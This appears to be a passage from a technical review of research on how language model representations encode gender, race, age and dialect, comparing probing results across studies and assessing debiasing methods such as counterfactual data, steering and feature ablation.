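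Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to retrain the system with a gender-swapped copy of the training data added, which cut the gap on the harder sentences from 29.6 points to 1.0. The score on stereotypical sentences fell to 65.9 and the score on the others rose to 64.9, while performance on ordinary text fell from 72.7 to 71.0. The other remedy, which required no retraining, was to average the vectors of each test sentence with those of a gender-swapped copy. This left a gap of 14.3 or 11.1 points, depending on which of the system's embeddings they neutralised.

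Both remedies need only a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother", rather than labels for each text. For this task, that group-level knowledge was enough to remove almost the whole gap. But the method relies on sentences that state a person's gender in words with a clear opposite, and the more successful remedy did not need to find gender in the embeddings. The result supports the argument's conclusion in one favourable case but does not support its second premise.

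### Biographies without names and pronouns

The scrubbed biographies allow a harder test because they lack first names and eleven gendered words, such as "she" and "Mr". To find out how much gender information remained, De-Arteaga and colleagues selected the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and drew 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each occupation. In this balanced sample, occupation alone does not predict gender.

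A logistic regression that used only which words occurred in a biography identified the person's gender with 65.5 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. A recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order, reached 68.2 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the whole network on the gender labels, so its score measures how much the biographies reveal about gender, not what an encoder had already learned. The words it consistently relied on most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", some of which are almost as explicit as a pronoun. Too many words were correlated with gender for it to be feasible to delete them all.

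In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. They trained a linear probe to predict a person's gender from the vector of the marker at the start of their biography, using equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The probe was 90.7 per cent accurate on the original biographies and 68.8 per cent accurate on versions scrubbed of explicit gender indicators.

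The second figure is only slightly above the 65.5 per cent that De-Arteaga and colleagues obtained from word occurrence alone. The samples differ, but by Garg's proposed standard, the wording is enough to explain most of the probe's success on scrubbed text. A classifier could still use the information, so the first premise still holds. But the result does not establish that RoBERTa had made connections that a method without labels could exploit.

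Orgad and colleagues also looked for the source of the gender signal that remained in the scrubbed biographies. They trained a classifier to predict gender from the words, deleted the most predictive words for each gender, and repeated the process. "Children" and "families" predicted women, while "software" and "sports" predicted men. Among nurses, "midwife" was one of the strongest predictors for women, and "emergency" and "forces" were among the strongest for men. Part of the remaining signal therefore reflects differences in specialism within an occupation. Scrubbing a longer list of gendered words would not remove these differences, and deleting them would remove information relevant to the job.

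### Where in the layers gender sits

In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) found a direction at every layer of the smaller BERT that separates male words from female ones well. They took the main direction of difference between two texts that were identical except for eleven gendered words, such as "queen" and "king", and tested it on other gendered words. At each layer, this direction stayed close to the one in the input vectors, which do not yet depend on context. Much of what BERT encodes about the gender of such words is therefore already present in its fixed vocabulary vectors, and the later layers pass it on.

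They also trained classifiers to label single words as male or female and then gave them neutral words such as "guest", "friend" and "owner". The classifiers had no neutral option and labelled 80 to 87 per cent of these words male, depending on the layer. This partly supports the idea that BERT treats male as the default, although the position of the classifier's boundary could explain part of this skew, as with the ELMo probe.

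The pattern across layers is different for whole biographies than for words that are female by definition, such as "queen", as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) found in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*. They used 396,347 biographies from the collection of De-Arteaga and colleagues to test both sizes of BERT, the standard RoBERTa, the smaller variant ALBERT, and JINA Embeddings, a newer encoder that developers use to retrieve documents for language models.

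Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured compression, which builds on the description length of Voita and Titov. Compression is the number of bits needed to send the gender labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. (The paper's formula inverts the fraction, but the reported values fit this version.) They calculated it at every layer, and did the same for networks of the same design with random weights. These random networks are a useful control because they have learned nothing, yet their vectors still reflect which words are in the text.

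In every model, compression fell through the early and middle layers, dropped below the random network's level near the end, and then rose to its highest point in the final layer, reaching 23.47 in the smaller BERT and 23.08 in the larger one. At 23.47, sending 1,000 labels takes about 43 bits instead of 1,000. The authors suggest that the models first set gender information aside in favour of general features of language and later restore it. The middle layers may instead hold the information in a form that is harder for a probe to read. The authors also conclude that larger models store more gender information, but the two final-layer figures do not support this.

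Scores this high almost certainly depend on pronouns. Each biography a probe mislabels adds at least one bit to the code length, so a compression of 23 allows fewer than 45 errors per 1,000 biographies. The probe on scrubbed biographies made more than 300 errors per 1,000. The layer pattern therefore shows where BERT encodes gender that is explicitly stated in a text, and subtler cues could be encoded in other layers.

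Training a model to predict occupations changes the picture. After Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned both BERTs and RoBERTa on that task, compression fell substantially, especially in the final layers, and often below that of the random networks. Orgad and colleagues had found the same with RoBERTa:

| RoBERTa model | Compression of gender |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 5.61 |
| Pretrained | 10.12 |
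| Fine-tuned on original biographies | 4.12 |
| Fine-tuned on scrubbed biographies | 1.70 |

An untrained network achieved more than half of the pretrained model's compression. A probe can still recover gender from the fine-tuned model, but less easily than from the pretrained one.

Swapping gendered words in training text can reduce how strongly a model encodes gender, as well as its errors on a task. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that pretraining BERT-large on gender-swapped text lowered its final-layer compression from 23.08 to 11.98. Applying the same technique after pretraining lowered it only to 20.34.

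Models that generate text may have a different pattern. In *It's How You Ask*, the probe for the gender of the name at the end of a prompt reached its peak accuracy of 0.717 at layer 5 of the Llama model, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 at most other layers. The prompts differ too much from biographies for a direct comparison, but the last layer may not always be the best place to look.

### When the context fails to change the word

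The ELMo probe showed that an occupation word's embedding encodes a pronoun's gender. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, obtained a less clear-cut result with a Dutch BERT that they trained from scratch on 508 books. They trained a linear classifier to separate male from female words, such as the Dutch for "king" and "queen", using up to 200 occurrences of each word. They tested it only on words it had not seen in training. Its accuracy rose from chance at the start of BERT's training to about 92 per cent after twenty passes through the text.

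The gender information was spread across multiple numbers in the 768-number vector. The most useful number gave 77 per cent accuracy by itself, but the full classifier stayed above 92 per cent without it. Many of the numbers could be used to identify male words well, but only a few worked well for female words.

Klein and colleagues then placed occupations in short sentences, such as the Dutch for "The woman is a plumber", and checked which side of the boundary the occupation word fell on. The side matched the person's gender in 82.5 per cent of stereotypical sentences and 43.7 per cent of the others. Dutch has female forms for some occupations. In sentences about women in stereotypically male occupations, accuracy was 83 per cent with the female form and 9 per cent with the general one.

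Klein and colleagues measured position along one direction, which they had learned from words like "king" and "queen", so their result does not show that the model ignores the word "woman". Zhao and colleagues trained their probe on occupation words and found the pronoun's gender in those words' embeddings. If the Dutch model also stores the stated gender and the occupation's stereotype in different directions, a probe trained on occupation words might recover the stated gender that Klein and colleagues' direction missed. The finding suggests that when methods locate gender with explicit words or descriptions and then apply the result to other text, the direction they find may mostly track stereotypes.

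### Current embedding services and large language models

Many developers now use commercial models to embed whole documents. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) includes two such models from OpenAI in a test on original and scrubbed biographies. The table lists their accuracy in predicting gender alongside the earlier results.

| Representation | Original biographies | Scrubbed biographies |
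|---|---|---|
| Word occurrence | – | 65.5% |
| Recurrent network | – | 68.2% |
| RoBERTa | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 99.2% | 76.6% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% |

Gender is at least as recoverable from contextual embeddings as from older ones. Whether contextual embeddings are better at capturing subtle cues depends on the samples. De-Arteaga and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues balanced women and men within each occupation. Without that balance, a probe can gain several points of accuracy by recognising occupations such as nurse and surgeon. The best probe on scrubbed text still misclassifies one person in five, compared with one in 200 when the gender markers are left in.

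*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports an even higher figure in a study of real applications to an academic programme. It embeds applicants' résumés, essays, letters and transcripts with text-embedding-3-large.

A linear model predicted the applicants' self-reported gender from these vectors with an AUC of 99.6 per cent, although the researchers had left gender out of the accompanying structured data. Letters of reference usually call the applicant "he" or "she", so the model probably relied on explicit markers here too. The case is still realistic, because an admissions office that embeds whole applications will pass those markers on to whatever model scores them.

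*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) studied first names in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. It derived a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaging each word's vectors over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts. One component dominated in most of the models, but two seemed necessary to capture the gender information in Mistral.

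They then tested whether this direction captured the gender of 470 first names, including many that both women and men have. A classifier given a name's full vector was 66 to 77 per cent accurate. A classifier given only the name's position along the gender direction did about as well, at 68 to 81 per cent, compared with 47 to 56 per cent for random directions. The researchers needed labelled names to train and score the classifiers, but not to find the direction. Nine word pairs were enough to locate most of the gender information that a probe could find in the names, which is direct but limited support for the second premise.

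A name's position along the gender direction also depended on context. An and colleagues gave the models prompts that mentioned a name, stated an occupation and then repeated the name. The second mention lay further towards the female side than the first when the occupation was stereotypically female, and further towards the male side when it was stereotypically male. Names common to both genders moved most, while strongly male or female names mostly stayed in place, except in OLMo. A method that infers gender from the embedding of an ambiguous name may therefore be detecting the person's occupation.

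## Evidence for race, dialect, age, place and the traits of users

English pronouns mark gender but not race, age or religion, and most writers never state these attributes. Evidence for them therefore depends more on indirect signals, such as dialect and topic.

### Authors' gender and age

Lauscher and colleagues tested whether embeddings from RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, encode an author's gender or age. They used five collections of English text. Reviews from the website Trustpilot came with the author's self-reported gender and age, and the age test compared authors under 35 with authors over 45. The other four collections had only gender labels: Facebook posts by members of Congress, Facebook posts by other public figures, posts on Reddit, and posts on the fitness site Fitocracy.

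The probe was a small neural network. With the larger RoBERTa, its F1 score for gender was 80.7 on posts by public figures but only 57.3 on posts by members of Congress. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that formal writing contains less information about its author. Public figures also work in many fields, so the probe may have detected differences in topic.

The models needed a great deal of text to learn these attributes. Lauscher and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million to 30 billion words. Each tenfold increase up to 1 billion words raised the average F1 score by at most 2.6 points, while the increase from 1 billion to 30 billion raised it by 8.6 points. The information was spread across many layers, and fine-tuning a model on another task, such as sentiment analysis, sometimes removed part of it from the last five to ten layers.

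Evidence on place and religion is scarcer. In *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) searched Reddit comments for statements such as "I am from" and found at least two attributes for each of about 61,600 users. In a manual check, 94 per cent of the location labels were correct, but only 78 per cent of the religion labels. They then trained separate static embeddings for each group. The nearest neighbours of "health" included the video game terms "regen" and "mana" for younger users, and "insurance" and "reform" for older users. Groups therefore use words differently enough for a model to learn the differences, at least when someone supplies the labels.

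### Dialect

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared language models' hidden states for parallel texts in Standard American English and in other dialects, including African American English. The vectors for the two versions were dissimilar at the input, where different spellings produce different tokens. They became much more alike in the middle layers and diverged again near the output. Random noise and translation produced a similar pattern. But African American English reduced accuracy on the ReDial benchmark by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for noise and translation.

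The hidden states may still encode dialect despite the similar patterns. Dialect and noise could move a vector equally far but in different directions, and a probe could then distinguish them. Average similarity is therefore a poor test of whether hidden states encode demographic information.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) uses "probing" to mean a test of association, which measures how strongly a model links words such as personality traits to texts in African American English compared with texts in Standard American English. In one setting, the paired texts have the same meaning and differ only in dialect. In the other, they also differ in content, because people who use different dialects tend to write about different topics. The second setting is closer to real use, but a difference found there could come from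 dialect, topic or both.

### Classifiers that respond to the author's group

A classifier can come to depend on an author's group without ever seeing a group label. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) showed this in *The Authors Matter* with three collections of tweets, including the Twitter dialect data. Each training set had equal numbers of positive and negative examples and equal numbers of texts from two groups. But 80 per cent of the first group's texts were positive and 80 per cent of the second group's were negative, so the author's group helped to predict whether a text was positive.

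The table shows the false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative texts that the classifier labelled positive.

| Task | First group / second group | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | White / Black | 47.0% | 23.4% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | White / Black | 48.7% | 16.0% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Men / women | 23.9% | 12.3% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | 18–34 / 35 and over | 24.9% | 9.9% |
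| Hate speech | White / nonwhite | 80.3% | 1.8% |

The second task allows a rough comparison of attributes. The groups differed by 33 points for race, 15 for age and 12 for gender, which suggests that race was easier to detect from the tweets than age or gender. But the race labels in the dialect data came partly from the words of the tweets, which gives race an advantage in this comparison.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the words responsible. They trained one classifier for the task and another to predict the author's group, then estimated how much each classifier relied on each word. The more unbalanced the training data, the more the two classifiers relied on the same words. In one example, the task classifier correctly labelled a sentence with "yes" and "going" as positive, but labelled it negative when it contained "yup" and "goin" instead.

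These experiments used a convolutional network as the classifier, not a contextual encoder. So they show that tweets contain enough information about their authors to bias a classifier, but not that a pretrained encoder already separates the groups.

### Race as a label, a country or a language

Texts about people can reveal race more directly. *Tracing the Latent Threads* trained linear probes on Qwen, Mistral and Llama models to tell whether a machine-generated toxic statement was about Asian, Black, Latino or Native American people. Accuracy was about 75 per cent.

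The researchers then checked which vocabulary words lay furthest along the direction for each group. In Mistral, these included "black" and "African" for Black people, and country names such as "Mexico", "Colombia" and "Chile" for Latino people.

A second experiment used sentences from clinical notes. Some mentioned the patient's race directly, and others indirectly, for example by referring to a Spanish interpreter. In Llama, direct mentions of Black patients were linked to words such as "black" and "African", but indirect mentions were linked to "Haiti" and "Caribbean". Indirect mentions of white patients were linked to "Russia" and "Moscow". A direction found with the sentence "This patient is Black" may therefore miss a patient whose notes mention only Haiti. This is a problem for the second premise. The problem is much smaller for gender, because a few pairs such as "he" and "she" cover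 many of the explicit cases.

### What language models infer about their users

A chatbot user is also an author, and several messages may reveal more about the user than a single message does. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested this with 14,000 simulated conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The conversations covered thirteen groups defined by age, gender, race and socio-economic status.

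Each conversation began with an introduction that either stated the user's group ("Hello, I am a Hispanic woman") or left it out. In each of the next six rounds, the user asked about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. These were neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers took most of the 404 stereotypical items from social science articles. Because they controlled the introduction and the topics separately, they could measure how a stereotype affected the model with and without a stated identity.

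They measured the model's picture of the user in three ways:

- They added the words "I think the race of this user is" (or the age, gender or status) and applied a linear probe to the hidden states. The probe could choose any of the groups or "no information".
- After the same words, they calculated the surprisal of each group's name, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The group with the lowest surprisal is the one the model finds most likely.
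- They asked the model questions. A direct question was "What is my race?", and an indirect one was "Who are some authors from my ethnic background?"

The researchers trained the probes only on introductions, where accuracy reached 100 per cent. By Garg's standard this is weak evidence of inference, because the introductions name the group and a list of words would identify it just as well. Testing the same probes later in the conversation is more useful.

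After the user had stated a group and then discussed only neutral topics for six rounds, the probes still identified the group in more than 90 per cent of Llama's conversations for every attribute. The figures for OLMo were lower, at 67 per cent for age and 44 per cent for gender. For socio-economic status, the probe on Gemma was still 99.8 per cent accurate, but Gemma's accuracy when asked directly had fallen from 61 per cent to zero. A model's failure to name a group is therefore poor evidence that its hidden states don't encode that group.

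In the next test, the user did not state a group. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe predicted each group, first after six neutral rounds and then after six rounds of items stereotypical of that group.

| Group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35.6 → 92.6 | 0.1 → 20.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Men | 60.6 → 71.9 | 0.3 → 10.9 | 1.5 → 10.5 |
| Asian | 7.4 → 98.8 | 0.0 → 24.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
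| Black | 28.1 → 87.0 | 0.0 → 13.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Hispanic | 0.0 → 89.0 | 0.0 → 53.8 | 0.0 → 5.4 |
| White | 7.9 → 26.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Children | 100.0 → 99.8 | 90.4 → 94.8 | 0.9 → 35.5 |
| Teenagers | 0.0 → 41.8 | 0.0 → 20.3 | 0.0 → 0.6 |

Stereotypes clearly affected Gemma's and Llama's hidden states, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models. The probe labelled almost every user of Gemma a child after both stereotyped and neutral conversations, so the 99.8 per cent in the row for children is not evidence that stereotypes had an effect. The probe was trained on short introductions and may not work properly on longer conversations. The added words also prompt the model to guess, so the experiment shows what a model can work out when prompted. The information may be harder to extract from the vectors of the conversation itself.

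Stereotypes affected answers to indirect questions but almost never changed answers to direct ones. After a conversation about stereotypically Hispanic items, 34.3 per cent of Llama's indirect answers mentioned Hispanic people and no other group, compared with none after neutral conversations.

### When a stereotype overrides a stated identity

In the last kind of conversation, users stated one group and then discussed items stereotypical of another. The probe on Gemma's hidden states often predicted the group associated with the items instead of the stated one. When non-binary users discussed stereotypically female items, the probe labelled 59.8 per cent of them female and 37.1 per cent non-binary. When Black users discussed stereotypically Hispanic items, it labelled 74.2 per cent of them Hispanic and 23.9 per cent Black. Stereotypically white items had little effect, and the probe still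 labelled 97.0 per cent of the Black users and 98.6 per cent of the Asian users who discussed them correctly.

Llama was more resistant, and its errors mainly concerned gender. The probe labelled 38.6 per cent of women as men after they discussed stereotypically male items. It also labelled 54.2 per cent of white users as Asian after they discussed stereotypically Asian items, but it made the same mistake for about a quarter of white users after neutral conversations.

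These results matter for any method that uses a model's representations to fill in missing group labels. A man who likes clothes design may end up on the female side of a gender direction even after saying that he is a man. The method would then count him as a woman when comparing the groups, and it would make such errors mostly with people who don't fit the stereotype.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct the hidden states by steering. They multiplied the probe's weights for a chosen class by a constant and added the result to the hidden states at ten of the later layers. Steering towards the user's stated group worked well. For non-binary users who discussed stereotypically female items, the share of Gemma's conversations in which "non-binary" had the lowest surprisal rose from 1.6 to 83.6 per cent. If the constant was too large, the model produced repetitive nonsense.

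When the user had not stated a group, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead, and this mostly failed. Mentions of the stereotyped group in indirect answers rose from 34.3 to 42.0 per cent for Hispanic people in Llama, and from 32.5 to 43.8 per cent for Black people in OLMo. Gemma's answers about gender improved, with mentions of women falling from 40.2 to 34.6 per cent. This unreliable version of steering is closer to mitigation without per-text labels than the successful version, which relied on the group each user had stated.

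### Real conversations and their topics

Few real users mention a stereotypical food or hobby in every message. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* used real conversations from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants had reported their own demographic details. The best probes on Gemma and Llama reached a macro F1 score (the average of each group's F1 score) of only about 40 with all groups included, and about 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size.

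The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer the users' attributes from 7,481 PRISM conversations. The table compares its F1 scores with those from always choosing the largest group.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
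| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat this baseline only for English proficiency and gender. Its answers do not reveal everything in its hidden states, just as Gemma's answers left out socio-economic status, but the probe scores for the smaller models were also low. A single ordinary conversation seems to contain much less recoverable information about its author than six stereotypical items do.

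The conversations still affected the models' advice, mainly through their topics. Gemma's average salary recommendations to two users differed by $1,483 if they shared a topic and a demographic group, and by $1,508 if they shared only the topic. For users with different topics, the gap was $1,677 within a group and $1,681 between groups.

Topic can still be a proxy for a demographic group. Younger users more often discussed looking for a job, and the models recommended lower salaries after such conversations. To measure this overlap, the researchers predicted the models' advice from users' groups and many features of their conversations, with and without the topic. Including the topic reduced the influence of the demographic features by about 15 per cent (the average of the medians across settings), so topic explains only a small part of the already small demographic effect. It might explain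 more with finer categories, since PRISM has only 22 topic clusters and they cover 70 per cent of its conversations.

### Four signals for the same group

If a model had a single internal representation of "Black user", different ways of signalling that group should affect its answers in similar ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled race through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male".

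For each signal, they calculated how much it changed the model's answer to each request, then correlated the changes across requests. A correlation of 1 would mean that two signals had the same pattern of effects. Names and explicit labels for the same group had a correlation of about 0.84, while dialect had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with the other signals. The pattern depended more on the type of signal than on the group. The same type of signal had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and white users, while different types of signal for the same group had a correlation of about 0.66.

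Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to choose between "Black", "White" and "Unknown" for each user. The table shows how often the models chose "Black" when the signal was meant to indicate a Black user.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

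OLMo never chose "Black" on the basis of dialect, but dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. It may have been responding to the wording itself, or its hidden states may have contained an inference about race that did not appear in its answer. Tonneau and colleagues did not probe those states. The signals also affected readability, which predicted the answers for every combination of model and task. An earlier conversation made the text more complex, while African American English made it simpler.

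These differences could change the outcome of a bias test. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal indicated an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true of gender in eight of the nine.

### How far the first premise extends

The first premise holds for race, age and socio-economic status when the text states them, and often when it contains strong stereotypical cues. It is weaker for the traits of people who write ordinary text, where results depend heavily on the kind of writing. For real conversations with a chatbot, the evidence shows little more than that users' traits can be recovered somewhat better than chance. A developer who wants to reduce bias against older users, for example, cannot assume that a model separates older from younger users as cleanly as it separates "he"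 from "she".

"Race" also means different things in these experiments. In the Twitter data it is mostly dialect, in the clinical notes it can be a country or a language, and in the simulated conversations it is a set of foods and hobbies. Each signal misses some members of the group, as dialect does in the data of Blodgett and colleagues. For example, an Asian user may never mention miso soup. Removing one signal may leave the others untouched, so group-level knowledge would have to include how each group appears in the particular texts.

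Hardly any evidence exists for some groups. Lauscher and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues treated gender as binary. Neplenbroek and colleagues included non-binary users but found no stereotypical items for them, so they could test only whether the models retained a stated identity. The clinical notes included only three patients labelled Native American or Alaska Native, too few to study. The evidence on religion is limited to static embeddings and real conversations in which Kimi did no better than the baseline. None of these experiments tested disability. Lauscher and colleagues tested multilingual models only on English text, so their results do not show whether the models recover an author's age or gender in other languages.

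## Encoding a group and treating it unfairly

A model can encode a person's gender and still treat women and men alike. Elazar and Goldberg's argument shows only that a decision cannot depend on a group that the vector does not predict. If the vector predicts the group, the decision may or may not depend on it. This matters for the third premise because removing information that a classifier ignores cannot make its decisions fairer.

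### What counts as using an attribute

Suppose a classifier gives a biography with vector h a surgeon score of w·h, where w is its list of weights. Let u be a direction of length 1 that separates women from men. Moving h a distance d along u, and changing nothing else, changes the score by

w·(h + du) − w·h = d(w·u)

If w·u is zero, moving h along u doesn't change the score, even if a probe can predict gender from h perfectly. If w·u is −0.5 and women are on average 2 units further along u than men, women lose an average of one point for their gender alone.

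Under a causal definition, a model uses an encoded attribute for a decision if changing the attribute in the representation, while holding the rest fixed, changes the output. Swapping "he" and "she" in the text is a less specific test because it does not show which part of the representation is responsible. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) addresses this by treating neurons as intermediate steps and measuring how much of the effect of a changed prompt passes through them.

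Another approach is to remove the attribute. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased linguistic properties from BERT's final vectors, one at a time, until a linear probe could do little better than the majority baseline. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
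|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could recover both the part of speech and the start of a phrase from BERT, but BERT needed only the part of speech to predict words. Across the six properties in the experiment, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important a property was to BERT's predictions. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a model need not use the information a probe can find.

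It is hard to erase one kind of information without changing others. Erasing gender from biographies might also remove the difference between midwives and emergency nurses, and the classifier's output could then change for that reason. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal did more damage than the original erasure method in two of three cases. This did not happen with two more precise methods, so they provide better evidence of what a model uses.

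### Gender that a model needs

In "Anna thanked Peter because he had helped her", a reader needs the gender of the names to work out who helped whom. A model that encoded gender but ignored it would often get such sentences wrong. In the occupation task of De-Arteaga and colleagues, by contrast, the pronoun in "She performs heart surgery" should not affect the prediction. A classifier may still gain accuracy by using the pronoun, because most surgeons in the data are men, but it will then miss more of the female surgeons.

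*Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) separates the gender that a text states from the gender that people associate with a word. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) illustrates the difference with two prompts. A model should favour "he" after "The king laughed because" but have no preference after "The salesperson laughed because".

Limisiewicz and Mareček tried to remove the stereotype and keep the stated gender in two sizes of BERT and in ELECTRA, another encoder. Like Kurita and colleagues, they measured on a logarithmic scale how much revealing an occupation shifts the model's predictions between "he" and "she". "Nurse" scored −2.85 in the smaller BERT, so revealing the word divides the ratio of "he" to "she" by about 17.

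They then trained a probe that rotates the vectors into new coordinates and learns how much each coordinate contributes to the stereotype and to the stated gender. One filter neutralised every coordinate that contributed to the stereotype, while a second spared those that contributed more to the stated gender. The table gives the results of filtering the top two layers. The stereotype score is the average squared score for 104 gender-neutral nouns, and pronoun accuracy is measured on paragraphs where a name usually indicates the person's gender.

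| Model and measure | Original | Stereotype removed | Stated gender spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT, stereotype | 0.099 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Larger BERT, pronoun accuracy | 79.9% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| Smaller BERT, stereotype | 0.504 | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| Smaller BERT, pronoun accuracy | 73.2% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| ELECTRA, stereotype | 0.367 | 0.073 | 0.101 |
| ELECTRA, pronoun accuracy | 65.2% | 48.5% | 69.1% |

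Sparing the stated gender preserved more pronoun accuracy than the first filter in all three models, but left slightly more of the stereotype. Although meant to reduce gender bias, the first filter was especially harmful to women in ELECTRA, making the model much more likely to use "he" for them. Accuracy on female pronouns fell from 62.4 to 24.9 per cent, while accuracy on male pronouns rose from 68.0 to 72.1 per cent.

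The second filter suits a program that writes text about people, but not one that sorts them into occupations. Limisiewicz and Mareček acknowledge that an occupation classifier could still learn to rely on the gender information that the filter keeps. To decide what to remove, a developer therefore has to know what the system is for as well as which groups matter.

### Removing a stereotype while keeping recognition

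Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, depend on the same internal features as the model's ability to recognise demographic groups. By their standard, a feature should affect a task only if it is causally relevant to that task. Demographic information is relevant to recognising the gender or race of a name, but irrelevant to assigning a gender or race to an occupation. Assigning a level of education to an occupation is a mixed case, because some occupations require a degree.

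The prompts listed eight first names or occupations and told the model to write a label, such as "Male" or "Female", after each. The names came from a set of 400, spread evenly over two genders and four racial groups, and the occupations from a set of 41. Before any intervention, the model identified gender correctly for 87.3 per cent of names and race for 94.9 per cent.

They used sparse autoencoders to find the features responsible. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, which are often hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the hidden state into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Each feature has its own fixed direction, and the network reconstructs the hidden state by adding up the directions of the active features. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once.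 Many of the features respond to something recognisable. In an occupation classifier, for example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found some that respond to medical or academic terms and others that detect "he" or female names.

Researchers can ablate a feature by setting its value to zero, reconstructing the hidden state and letting the model continue from there. Shan and Mueller chose which features to ablate in two main ways. Attribution measures how much a feature f contributes to the model's answer y:

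IE = log p(y | f) − log p(y | f set to 0)

Calculating the indirect effect (IE) exactly for every feature would take too long, so they estimated it from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. The other method, correlation, selects features whose activity rises or falls with a demographic label. A feature can correlate strongly with the label "Black" without affecting the answer. For each method, they ablated the top 100 features in each layer. With these prompts, both methods ranked features using the model's own answers rather than the true group of each name, which was needed to measure recognition.

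The measure of stereotyping is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of labels for each occupation and an equal split. The reported values imply base-2 logarithms, so the maximum is 1 for gender and 2 for race. The table shows the effect of ablating features selected on the name tasks.

| Features ablated | Recognition of names | Stereotyping of occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
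| Gender: chosen by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender: chosen by correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race: chosen by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race: chosen by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |

Ablating the features selected by attribution reduced gender stereotyping by 6 per cent and racial stereotyping by 34 per cent, with little effect on the model's ability to recognise the groups. Ablating those selected by correlation made racial stereotyping worse, and ablating only the features that both methods had selected nearly doubled it, to 1.784. Methods that select the parts of a representation most closely linked to a group may therefore miss the parts that produce the stereotype.

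Nearly all of the average reduction in gender stereotyping came from cook, CEO and supervisor, and most occupations did not change at all. Racial stereotyping fell sharply for sheriffs and engineers but rose for janitors and carpenters. Each occupation appeared only eight times, so a few different answers could change its score considerably.

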